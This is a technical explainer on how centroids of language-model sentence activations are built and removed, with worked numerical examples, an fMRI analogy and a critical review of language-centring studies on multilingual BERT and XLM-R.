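# Centroids of sentence activations in language models: how they are built, what removing them shows, and what they cannot show

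## What is a centroid of sentence activations, and what is it supposed to isolate?

A centroid of sentence activations is the average of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, over a group of sentences. Researchers choose sentences that have one thing in common, such as a grammatical pattern, a meaning or a language. Averaging should largely cancel whatever differs from sentence to sentence and leave what the sentences share. Researchers then use the centroid to represent something they can't locate directly inside a large network, such as the grammar of a sentence without its words.

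Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, built centroids of sentence activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to compare them with brain recordings. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, built centroids for both grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

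### From a sentence to one vector

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting list of numbers (a vector) and then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes each revision as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

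Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token by itself. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Many researchers also call it an activation or a representation; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses those two words interchangeably. The GPT-2 that Caucheteux and colleagues studied has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, so a six-token sentence produces 72 hidden states.

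Each of those vectors belongs to a single token, so to compare sentences, researchers choose a layer and reduce its token vectors to one sentence vector. This is called pooling. They can average the hidden states of all the tokens, concatenate those of the last N tokens, or keep only that of the last token.

Averaging works for sentences of any length, but its best-known drawback is that it loses word order. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) describes average pooling as permutation invariant, meaning that any reordering of the same words gives an identical vector. This is exactly true of fixed word vectors, where "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Averaging hidden states loses somewhat less, because attention has already mixed in the context, so "dog" has a different vector at the start of a sentence than at the end. Traces of order can therefore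 survive, although the average does not record which position each vector came from.

Averaging also discards the spread of the token vectors, so two sentences can have the same centroid even if their token vectors scatter quite differently around it. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) scored how badly this happens, from 0 (not at all) to 1, over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT, an older model that reads text but does not generate it, averaged 0.396, while a descendant of BERT with extra training for comparing texts averaged 0.018. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have had no such extra training, so the low score is weak evidence that centroid studies using them avoid the problem. Averaging also dilutes a signal that is active in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out.

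Concatenation keeps positions separate because each block of numbers always comes from the same place in the sentence. But every sentence must supply the same number of tokens, so the shortest one sets the limit. Acevedo and colleagues used sentences of six to ten words and joined the last six tokens to compare grammar and the last three to compare meaning. Information from earlier tokens is lost unless attention has carried it forward. Concatenation also makes the vectors longer, with six GPT-2 hidden states producing 4,608 numbers.

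The last token's hidden state can be a poor summary of a sentence, even though it is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence in models that generate text from left to right. In these models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared averaging the hidden states of all tokens with using only the last one on document retrieval, using a ranking score that runs to 100. With Mistral-7B, averages scored 42.10 on a set of scientific claims and last tokens scored 0.35. On a set of arguments, they scored 45.66 and 10.66. Their explanation is that an early word affects the last-token vector only through its influence on one position, which can fade with depth, while an average collects the word's influence at every later position.

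Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared all three methods on DeepSeek-V3. They tested how well closeness among English sentences predicts closeness among their Italian translations. Averaging did best, followed by concatenation and then the last token alone. Averaging plausibly beat concatenation because exact token positions mean little across two languages. For grammar, the 2026 study by Acevedo and colleagues found the opposite order for these two methods, with sentences that share a pattern more alike under concatenation. The choice of pooling therefore favours one kind of property over another before anyone computes a centroid.

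### Cosines and probes

Most measurements on these vectors start from the dot product, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries. The dot product of (6, 4) and (2, 2) is 12 + 8 = 20. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

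A probe is a simple test for reading a property from the vectors. It is often a linear classifier, which takes the dot product of a vector with learned weights and uses the result to pick a category, but it can also be a retrieval test. Acevedo and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict which of 96 grammatical patterns a sentence follows, and a retrieval test to check whether the vector for a sentence's paraphrase is among the three with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence's own vector.

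Probes and raw distances can give different results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) trained linear classifiers to detect 17 concepts in passages, using three models, and compared 19 pooling rules. The score was the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The last token scored 0.7640 and the best rule 0.7799, a much smaller gap than in the retrieval results. The tasks and texts differ, but the contrast suggests that a last-token vector can hold information that barely affects its raw distances to other vectors.

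A good probe score can mislead in the other direction too. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), a probe had to tell which of two words came first in a sentence. It did surprisingly well on averages of fixed word vectors, which don't record word order. When the experimenters gave the probe only the two words, without the sentence vector, its accuracy hardly changed, because it could get most of the answers from general patterns of English word order.

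### The centroid and its additive assumption

For k sentence vectors from one group, all taken at the same layer, the centroid is

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / k

A centroid is named for what its sentences share. A syntax centroid averages the activations of sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings. A semantic centroid averages those of sentences with the same meaning, usually translations of one sentence. A language centroid averages those of many unrelated sentences in one language. A difference in means is the centroid of one group minus the centroid of a contrasting group, such as passages with and without hedging.

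For the sentence "We must carefully observe the rules", the syntax centroid of Acevedo and colleagues includes "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". The semantic centroid averages the activations of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither centroid includes the sentence itself. If a sentence were one of five in its own centroid, it would make up a fifth of the average, and removing the centroid would also remove part of the sentence's own activation.

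Behind all of this stands an assumption about how the vectors are put together:

sentence vector = global mean + shared part of the group + everything else

The global mean is the average over all sentences in the dataset, whatever their group. A large component common to all vectors makes unrelated items look similar, so researchers often subtract the global mean before computing cosines, as *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does for word vectors.

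The most similar published equation is in Song and Zhong (2023), *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They write each hidden state as the sum of a global mean, the average effect of its position, the average effect of the text it belongs to, and a residual. The residual contains the effects that depend on position and text in combination. They compare this decomposition with analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for splitting measurements into average effects.

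Any collection of vectors, grouped in any way, can be split like this. If the shared part is the group's average minus the global mean, and the remainder is each vector minus its group's average, then the remainders average to zero in each group by construction. The split becomes a substantive claim only when the shared part is taken to be the group's grammar (or meaning, or language) and nothing else.

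Caucheteux and colleagues state that claim as a formula. For every sentence w′ with the same syntax as a sentence w,

Ψ(w′) = ψ̄ + z(w′)

Here Ψ(w′) stands for the model's activations, ψ̄ for the syntactic representation common to all such sentences (the global mean is part of it), and z(w′) for a random perturbation that contains everything non-syntactic. If the perturbations have a mean of zero, the expected value of Ψ(w′) is ψ̄. By the law of large numbers, the average over k independently drawn sentences then converges to ψ̄ as k grows.

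A centroid isolates the property its sentences share only if two conditions hold. Everything else in the activations must average to zero within the group. The parts must also add, so that a grammatical pattern contributes the same vector whatever words fill it. The law of large numbers guarantees neither condition, only that the average converges on the group's mean, which may include other properties.

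### Four sentences in two dimensions

Suppose a model had hidden states of just two numbers, and four sentences gave these made-up vectors:

| | About dogs | About banks |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | (6, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Question | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |

The global mean is (4, 3). The centroid of the statements is (6, 3) and that of the questions is (2, 3), so the shared part of the statements is (6, 3) − (4, 3) = (2, 0). The difference in means between statements and questions is (4, 0); the global mean cancels because both centroids contain it. Subtracting the statement centroid from the statement about dogs leaves (0, 1), which is purely its topic, so the method works as intended in this example.

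The example also shows how the global mean can make unrelated sentences look similar. The statement about dogs and the question about banks share neither form nor topic, yet the cosine of their vectors, (6, 4) and (2, 2), is 0.98. Subtracting the global mean leaves (2, 1) and (−2, −1), whose cosine is −1.

If the group's other content doesn't average out, subtracting the centroid removes some of that content too. If both statements in the sample had been about dogs, the centroid would be (6, 4). Subtracting it from the statement about dogs would leave (0, 0), removing the topic as well as the grammar.

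A failure of additivity can also be harder to notice. If the two questions swap vectors, so that the one about dogs is (2, 2) and the one about banks is (2, 4), the second number still identifies the topic perfectly for anyone who knows whether the sentence is a statement or a question. But the centroids of the sentences about dogs and the sentences about banks are now both (4, 3), the same as the global mean. A researcher who relied on averages would conclude that these vectors contain no information about topic.

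### How many sentences are enough?

Even when both conditions hold, a small group leaves some noise in its centroid. Write σ² for the average squared length of one perturbation. The error of the centroid is the sum of k perturbations divided by k. Squaring that sum gives k squared terms, worth σ² each on average, plus cross terms between different sentences. The cross terms vanish on average if the sentences are independent and the perturbations have mean zero. What remains is kσ² / k², so

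expected squared error = σ² / k

How much this matters depends on the size of the shared part. The last column of the table is calculated for a typical perturbation whose squared length is four times that of the shared part, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

| Sentences (k) | Squared error, as a share of σ² | Typical error, as a share of σ | Noise in the centroid's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
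| 5 | 20% | 45% | 44% |
| 6 | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 4% |

In practice, a centroid may be the average of only five or six sentences. Acevedo and colleagues kept only grammatical patterns with at least five sentences (the average is about 22, from 2,098 sentences in 96 patterns), and they built each semantic centroid from six translations. Those translations are hardly independent, because Spanish and Italian versions of a sentence will tend to depart from the shared meaning in similar ways. If the perturbations have an average correlation of 0.2 with one another, the squared error for six sentences is a third of σ² instead of a sixth, the same as for three independent sentences. Adding more sentences with the same average correlation cannot reduce the error below a fifth of σ².

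Caucheteux and colleagues averaged the activations of ten sentences for each syntactic structure. To check whether ten was enough, they computed the cosine between the average over k sentences and the average over k − 1, for k up to 15, and found it stable from about eight sentences on. This check is lenient because an average can change very little with each added sentence and still be inaccurate. The tenth sentence shifts the average by an expected squared distance of σ²/90, where σ² is the variance across sentences, while the expected squared error that remains is σ²/10, nine times as much. A stable average also may not reflect grammar alone, which the researchers tested separately with probes.

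## What does removing a centroid do to measured similarity?

Researchers remove a centroid c from a sentence vector x in one of two ways. Subtraction takes away the whole centroid:

x − c

Projection removal takes away only the part of x that lies along the centroid's direction:

x − (x·c / |c|²) c

Here x·c is the dot product and |c|² is the squared length of the centroid. Multiplying c by the fraction gives the multiple of c closest to x, so subtracting it from x leaves a vector perpendicular to c.

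In the earlier made-up example, subtracting the statement centroid, (6, 3), from the statement about dogs, (6, 4), left (0, 1). Projection removal instead subtracts 48/45 times the centroid, or (6.4, 3.2), because the statement's dot product with the centroid is 48 and the centroid's squared length is 45. This leaves (−0.4, 0.8).

Projection removal depends only on the centroid's direction, so doubling the centroid's length would change the result of subtraction but not of projection removal. Projection removal also erases all differences between sentences along that direction, but subtracting the same vector from every sentence leaves the distances between them unchanged.

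Both operations can change the measured similarity of two sentences for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar or meaning.

### When sentences are in their own centroid

Suppose a researcher subtracts a group's centroid from the same n sentences that went into it. The residuals then sum to zero, and so does the squared length of their sum. That squared length consists of n squared lengths, which are positive, and n(n − 1) dot products between different residuals (counting each pair twice). The dot products must therefore be negative overall. If all the residuals have the same length, simple algebra gives their average pairwise cosine:

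average cosine = −1/(n − 1)

The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their centroid, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Any two different vectors become opposites when their centroid is subtracted, however similar they were. The effect is smaller in larger groups. If the n residuals are equal in length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five sentences and about −0.01 for 100. If their lengths differ, the average can differ from this formula, but the dot products between pairs still sum to a negative number.

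Brain-imaging researchers ran into the same arithmetic years earlier. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner estimates activity in many small volumes of brain tissue called voxels, and the responses of all the voxels to one kind of picture form a vector. Before correlating these vectors, many researchers subtract the mean pattern, which is the average over all kinds of picture. (A correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting each vector's own average entry.)

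Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated 100 voxels responding to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. They set the correlation between the face patterns from the two halves to 0.7 and all other correlations to about 0.3. The 0.3 represented activity common to every condition, so only faces had a pattern of their own.

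Subtracting the mean pattern within each half made faces and houses in the same half perfectly anti-correlated. Across the halves, the correlation of faces with faces fell to equal that of houses with houses. The simulation's settings imply a value of about 0.29 for both. A researcher who saw only the processed data might conclude that the region responds reliably to houses, although that correlation comes entirely from the faces.

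Garrido and colleagues advised researchers to work with the original data, without the subtraction, though they allowed exceptions, such as when all the conditions are extremely highly correlated. They also accepted that the subtraction does no harm if researchers only want to know whether two conditions can be told apart.

Later work on classification supports that last point. Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, subtracted the average of all trials in a scanner run from each trial in that run. Estimated activity tends to drift between runs for all types of trial together, which makes it harder to find a classification boundary that works in every run. In data from 14 people reading plain and mirror-reversed words, the subtraction raised accuracy by a median of 3.6 percentage points with one method of estimating activity and 2.7 points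 with another, though the second gain was not statistically significant.

In Lee and Kable's simulations, centring reduced classifier accuracy when one run had many more trials of one type and the other run had the reverse, because each run's average then contained part of the difference that the classifier needs. They did not test similarity analysis, so their result doesn't contradict the advice of Garrido and colleagues. Centring within a balanced run preserves the difference between conditions, which is all a classifier needs, but a correlation also depends on where zero is.

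The same distinction applies to language models. Acevedo and colleagues trained their grammar probe on one set of sentences, tested it on another, and subtracted each set's own global mean. For each test sentence, the training set contained one syntax twin (a sentence with the same grammatical pattern and an unrelated meaning). Both sets therefore had the same mix of patterns, which ruled out the imbalance that reduced accuracy in the fMRI simulations.

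### Noise from the sentences in the centroid

Building the centroid from other sentences avoids the forced negative cosines but introduces an error in the opposite direction. A centroid of k sentences still contains some of each one's individual content, so subtracting it from two new sentences adds the same noise to both residuals and makes them more alike.

Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, found this effect in simulated brain data. Their control condition shared its nonspecific activity with every other condition, such as the response to a cue shown before each picture. Subtracting the average control pattern brought the measured correlations closer to the true ones, but they remained biased, and the bias grew with the noise. They proposed a statistical model that estimates the variance of the common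 pattern instead of subtracting a noisy estimate of the pattern itself.

The size of the effect for sentence vectors follows from a short calculation, which does not come from their paper. If the sentences are independent, the centroid's noise has an expected squared length of σ²/k, as before, where σ² is the average squared length of one sentence's individual part. After subtraction, this noise is all that the two residuals have in common, so their expected dot product is σ²/k. Each residual has an expected squared length of σ² + σ²/k. The cosine is therefore close to

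(σ²/k) / (σ² + σ²/k) = 1/(k + 1)

Subtracting the centroid cancels the part that the group's sentences share, so two sentences end up with about the same cosine whether they had much in common or nothing. With five sentences in the centroid, the cosine of a related pair might fall from 0.5 to 0.17. The cosine of an unrelated pair would rise from 0 to 0.17 if the researcher subtracted the average of five more unrelated sentences.

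Projection removal avoids the spurious rise. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a centroid of unrelated sentences is nearly perpendicular to both members of the pair, so projection removal takes away almost nothing and the cosine stays near 0.

For a related pair, suppose that the shared part and each individual part have a squared length of 1, and that k is 5. The two sentences have a dot product of 1 and squared lengths of 2, so their cosine starts at 0.5. The centroid has a squared length of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 and a dot product of 1 with each sentence. Projection removal lowers both the dot product of the pair and the squared length of each sentence by 1²/1.2, or 0.83. The new cosine is

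(1 − 0.83) / (2 − 0.83) = 0.14

For other values of k, the same steps give 1/(k + 2).

| Sentences in the centroid (k) | Unrelated pair (starts at 0), subtraction | Unrelated pair, projection removal | Related pair (starts at 0.5), subtraction | Related pair, projection removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For related sentences, the choice of operation matters little once the centroid contains more than a few sentences. Neither operation brings the cosine to zero, even though the shared part in this example is an additive vector. With k = 5, noise from the centroid makes up five sixths of what the two residuals still have in common after projection removal, and the remainder of the shared part makes up the other sixth. Some remaining similarity after an ablation is therefore not evidence that a model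 stores the rest of the property in a more complicated way.

Acevedo and colleagues observed the spurious rise in DeepSeek-V3. They took pairs of English paraphrases and subtracted the vector of a single Spanish translation from both members. This made the pairs look much more similar, whereas removing the projection along the same vector did not. They point to the model's first layers, where an English sentence has almost no component along its Spanish translation. Removing the projection there changes almost nothing, while subtraction adds the same new component to both paraphrases.

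A single translation corresponds to k = 1, where the calculated artefact is largest. The reported effect was smaller, though still present, with the average of all six translations, which also fits the calculation. Only the direction of these changes can be compared with the calculation, because the reported similarity score is not a cosine.

Their main experiments all use projection removal. For grammar, they removed from each original sentence a centroid built from the syntax twins, and from each twin a centroid built from the originals, so that the two members of a pair never lost the same vector. They did not do this for paraphrases, where both members of a pair lost their component along the same average of translations.

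### The part that all sentences share

Projection removal has its own weakness when the vectors have a large global mean, as they do in most language models. These vectors are spread around a point far from zero, so they all point in roughly the same direction. Researchers call this property anisotropy.

If the global mean has squared length G and the rest of each vector has squared length R, two sentences with nothing else in common have a cosine of about

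G / (G + R)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured both quantities using the average hidden state of each token type. In GPT-2, the length of the overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance of a token type from that mean was about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times at the last layer. By the formula, unrelated items would have cosines of roughly 0.6 in the early and middle layers and 0.9 at the last. In Google's Gemma-2, the ratio of distance to length started above 1 and settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers.

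*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found anisotropy scores from 0.491 to 0.997 across twelve models, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a raw cosine of 0.9 can mean quite different things from one model to another. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) found that the common component appears early in training and strengthens later.

The average activation of a group of texts also contains the global mean. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over 200 fantasy, 200 science-fiction and 200 sports stories, then looked up which words in the model's vocabulary best matched each average.

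At layer 29, the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same five best matches, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Subtracting the average over general web text changed the matches to include "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" for sports. The original averages already contained information about genre, but their common component had obscured it.

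Averages from a clustering algorithm show the same effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the cluster centroids of a small model, Pythia-160m, had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362. Subtracting the global mean beforehand reduced this to 0.002.

The global mean also makes cosines depend on sentence length when researchers average over all tokens. Averaging shrinks the tokens' individual parts but leaves their common part intact, so long sentences lie closer to the global mean than short ones. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives this effect for independent tokens. If the common and individual parts of each token have equal size, two unrelated sentences have a cosine of about 0.83 when each has five tokens and about 0.95 when each has 20. Acevedo and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed number of tokens from the end of each sentence.

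Projecting off a centroid that contains the global mean removes much of the global mean along with the group's shared part. To see how much this can matter, suppose the global mean has squared length 8, and the group's shared part and each sentence's individual part each have squared length 1. Assume also that all these parts are perpendicular to one another and that the centroids have no noise. The table gives the cosine of two sentences from the same group.

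| | Before removal | After removing another group's centroid | After removing their own group's centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the global mean | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Global mean subtracted first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If activations aren't centred first, subtracting even the wrong group's centroid lowers cosine similarity considerably, because it removes most of the global mean. Centroid studies therefore need a mismatched centroid as a control, and the extra drop from the matching centroid matters more than its total drop. Mismatched centroids also lowered similarity in DeepSeek-V3, and a shared component is one possible cause.

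Subtracting the global mean from all the vectors before computing any centroid removes this problem. The practice comes from work on fixed word vectors. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the mean of such vectors was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. They subtracted it, then removed the vectors' components along the two or three directions in which they still varied most. This improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. The two strongest of these directions largely tracked how common a word is, so a component can carry information even if it hurts similarity scores.

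In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) removed the global mean by both subtraction and projection removal. They tested 38 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search or classification, on more than 600 tasks, and estimated each model's mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Projection removal outperformed subtraction on retrieval in 35 models and on classification in 23.

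Compared with no correction, projection removal clearly improved classification in 29 models and clearly hurt it in none. The gains were small. In five models with reported average scores over all tasks, the change ranged from −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. The 38 models are also a favourable sample, because models with large means were added after early results suggested that these benefit most.

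Ren and colleagues attribute the advantage of projection removal to the fact that it ignores errors in the estimated length of the mean, while subtraction carries them into every vector. Sampling error is unlikely to matter much with 100,000 sentences, though. A mismatch between Wikipedia and the texts in the tasks seems a more likely source of error. Ren and colleagues also say that their scores do not isolate the mechanism.

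The global mean depends partly on the texts used to compute it. For one multilingual model, the mean over English sentences and the mean over ten languages had a cosine similarity of 0.973, so most of the mean comes from the model rather than from any particular language. Putting a classification instruction before each sentence changed the mean more, lowering its cosine similarity with the mean for plain sentences to 0.868. Researchers therefore need to estimate the global mean from text in the same format as the sentences they are studying.

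### Neighbour-rank similarity

The score that Acevedo and colleagues use compares neighbourhoods. Take a set A of N sentences and a set B of their partners, such as their syntax twins or paraphrases. For each sentence in A, rank the others in A by distance, and do the same within B. Write A(i, j) for the rank of item j among the neighbours of item i in set A, and B(i, j) for its rank in set B. Then

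similarity = 1 − (sum of B(i, j) where A(i, j) = 1, plus sum of A(i, j) where B(i, j) = 1) / N²

The first sum adds up the rank in B of each item's nearest neighbour in A. The second does the reverse. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the score is about 0. If the nearest neighbours always agree, the score is 1 − 2/N, which is practically 1 for large sets. For 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means the nearest neighbour in one set ranks, on average, about 300th in the other.

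The score uses only distances within each set, so it is high when the two sets have the same arrangement, even if sentences lie far from their partners. For the same reason, a global mean doesn't inflate the score the way it inflates a cosine. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the pairs, the score was about 0 at every layer.

They make a stronger claim as well, that the score is unaffected by a shift common to all the vectors. For ordinary distances this is true, because adding the same vector to two points leaves the distance between them unchanged. *Representational models* recommends such distances in brain imaging partly because they do not depend on the baseline. But before measuring distances, Acevedo and colleagues scale every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is

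1 + 1 − 2 × cosine = 2 − 2 × cosine

Ranking pairs by this distance is the same as ranking them by cosine, and adding the same vector to every activation changes the cosines, which can change the ranking. Among the vectors (1, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second, with a cosine of 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the third. Adding (0, 10) to all three gives (1, 10), (3, 11) and (1, 11). The nearest neighbour of the first is then the third, with a cosine of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.99 for the second.

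The claim therefore holds only if researchers subtract the global mean before they scale the vectors. Acevedo and colleagues describe doing this for their probes and for their breakdown of vector lengths, but not for the neighbour-rank scores. Even a score unaffected by shifts would not solve the problem, because the result of projecting off an uncentred centroid depends on the choice of zero point. Researchers could measure how much this affects the curves by centring the vectors and recomputing the scores from the paper's public code and data.

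Centring again forces the average cosine below zero, but with about 2,000 sentences it is only −0.0005. The effect becomes a serious problem when researchers compare the centroids of a few groups. After centring, the centroids of two equally large groups always point in exactly opposite directions. With six equally large groups, the average cosine between centroids is −0.2 if the centroids are equally long. Two languages compared by their centred averages would therefore look like opposites whatever the model had learned.

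## What did subtracting the average of each language show in multilingual models?

Language is the easiest property to build a centroid for, because researchers can collect thousands of sentences in a language without analysing their grammar or meaning. In the first experiments of this kind, researchers subtracted each language's centroid from the activations of sentences in that language and tested whether the remainder represented meaning.

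Most of these experiments used multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Its training data contained no translation pairs, so it was never directly trained to match an English sentence with its German translation.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, reasoned that if the model keeps language separate from meaning, adding the same vector to any English sentence's vector should lead to its German translation. They took 5,000 translated sentence pairs, subtracted the English vector from the German one in each pair, and averaged the differences, which gives the German centroid minus the English centroid. They then added this average to each English vector and checked whether the nearest German vector was the correct translation.

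### Centring each language

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser turned this into a general method in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) and extended the experiments in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They hypothesised that a sentence vector is the sum of a language part, which is similar for all sentences in a language, and a meaning part, which is the same in every language.

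Researchers sampled about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences of at least 20 characters in each language and averaged each sentence's hidden states at a given layer to get a sentence vector. They then subtracted each language's mean vector, or centroid, from every sentence vector in that language, which moved the language's average to zero.

Libovický and colleagues expected function words to dominate a language's centroid. Words such as "the" and "of" occur in most English sentences and in no German ones, so their effect remains after averaging over English sentences. The words that give a sentence its particular meaning vary from one sentence to the next, so their effects should largely cancel. This was an intuition, and the researchers did not measure which words contribute to a centroid.

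The table gives their results for averaged hidden states. XLM-R is a similar multilingual model trained on more text.

| Test | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the language, multilingual BERT (2019) | 91.9% | 28.5% |
| Identifying the language, multilingual BERT (2020) | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Finding a sentence's translation, multilingual BERT | 77.6% | 83.8% |
| Finding a sentence's translation, XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% |
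| Correlation with translation quality, multilingual BERT | none | 0.005 |

The two papers report different results for how well a linear classifier can identify the language after centring. Their translation scores for multilingual BERT are identical, so the sentence vectors are presumably the same, and the difference probably comes from the classifiers or the centroids.

The higher figure, 85.3%, is surprising. If all languages have exactly the same mean, a linear classifier trained in the usual way gains nothing from the vectors and can only guess. Centring did reduce accuracy to chance for averages of fixed word vectors, from 99.5% to 2.3% over 44 languages. The 85.3% accuracy suggests that the languages still had different means after centring, perhaps because the centroids weighted sentences differently from the classifier's training data.

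Libovický and colleagues tested translation retrieval on 3,000 sentences available in six languages. For every ordered pair of languages, they matched each sentence in the first to the nearest vector in the second. Centring helped, but a linear map fitted to at most a few thousand translated pairs did far better, reaching 98.3% accuracy with multilingual BERT and 99.6% with XLM-R. A constant shift therefore accounts for only part of the mismatch between languages.

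Centring barely helped to predict translation quality. The test used the cosine between a source sentence and its machine translation to predict how much a human translator would need to correct. The fitted linear map raised the correlation only to 0.163, while a model trained on the task reached 0.419. Judging a translation's quality depends on finer differences in meaning than finding it among 3,000 sentences, which may require little more than matching keywords.

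Libovický and colleagues also used multilingual BERT to match words between translated sentences, and it did about as well as standard alignment tools. They did not repeat the test with centred vectors, arguing that centring changes all the distances by the same amount. That is not true of cosine distance, which they used, so the effect of centring on this task remains unknown.

In *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Zhao, Eger and colleagues (2020) subtracted means and divided by standard deviations, computing both over batches of eight inputs. They tested 19 languages on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, after training only on English examples, and scoring machine translations against their source sentences.

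With multilingual BERT, this normalisation added 1.9 points on the first task and 1.7 on the second, translation scoring. With XLM-R, it added 2.5 and 27.1. XLM-R had started at 12.9 on translation scoring because it gave random word pairs cosines almost as high as those of true translations. Much of the 27-point gain may therefore come from removing a component common to all languages, the anisotropy problem described earlier, rather than from removing language identity.

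### Subtracting another language's centroid

Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, asked whether a language centroid contains specific grammatical properties. They used 25 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of how languages differ. One feature is whether a possessor comes before its noun ("Anna's house") or after it ("the house of Anna"). For each feature, they trained a probe on up to seven languages and tested it on a close relative of each, such as Spanish for Portuguese and French for Italian.

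They first subtracted each test language's own centroid, which they called self-neutralising. The probe's accuracy fell to chance for every language.

This result is weak evidence about grammar. Every Spanish sentence has the same label for a given feature, whether or not it contains a possessor, so the probe can succeed by detecting only that a sentence resembles Portuguese. Removing anything that identifies the language would remove that clue. Choenni and Shutova also trained the probe on the original vectors and did not retrain it after the subtraction, so a large shift in any direction might have lowered its accuracy.

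Cross-neutralising subtracts one language's centroid from the sentences of all the others. For each feature, accuracy fell mostly for languages that shared the subtracted language's value, and the affected languages differed from feature to feature. This suggests that the damage did not come only from moving the vectors, because that effect should not depend on the feature.

Subtracting the Spanish centroid from multilingual BERT's vectors lowered accuracy on the order of possessor and noun by an average of 50 percentage points in languages with the same order as Spanish, and raised it by 1 point in languages with a different order. Subtracting the Marathi centroid lowered accuracy by 84 points in languages with the same order as Marathi and didn't change it in the others. General damage to the vectors can't explain such a selective pattern, so cross-neutralising, which subtracts one language's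 centroid from another language's vectors, is the more informative test.

Choenni and Shutova concluded that the models encode these properties jointly across languages, but the pattern can arise without joint encoding. Suppose a model gives every Spanish sentence the vector (1, 0, 0), every French one (0, 1, 0) and every Marathi one (0, 0, 1), so the vectors for different languages have nothing in common. Spanish and French put the noun first, while Marathi puts the possessor first. A probe could learn to add the first two numbers, subtract the third, and answer "noun first" if the result is positive.

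French scores 1, which is correct. Subtracting the Spanish centroid turns French into (−1, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the probe does no better than chance. Marathi becomes (−1, 0, 1), and its score falls from −1 to −2, which is still correct. Subtracting a language's centroid lowers the probe's score for the value it assigns to that language, which makes every language with that value harder to classify correctly. The actual probe had a small hidden layer, so this arithmetic applies to it only approximately.

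One of Choenni and Shutova's findings fits this explanation. Even before any subtraction, the probe assigned Spanish the wrong value for how it forms yes-or-no questions. Subtracting the Spanish centroid then lowered accuracy in languages with the value the probe had assigned, and raised it by 26 points in languages that share Spanish's actual value. Choenni and Shutova take this to mean that the model encodes the wrong value for Spanish. The simpler reading is that the test results depend on the probe's decisions, whatever the model encodes.

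### From method to baseline

Models have changed a great deal since these experiments. Researchers now use centring mainly as a baseline for newer corrections. Much of the work on these corrections is on search across languages, where models tend to rank documents in the query's language too high.

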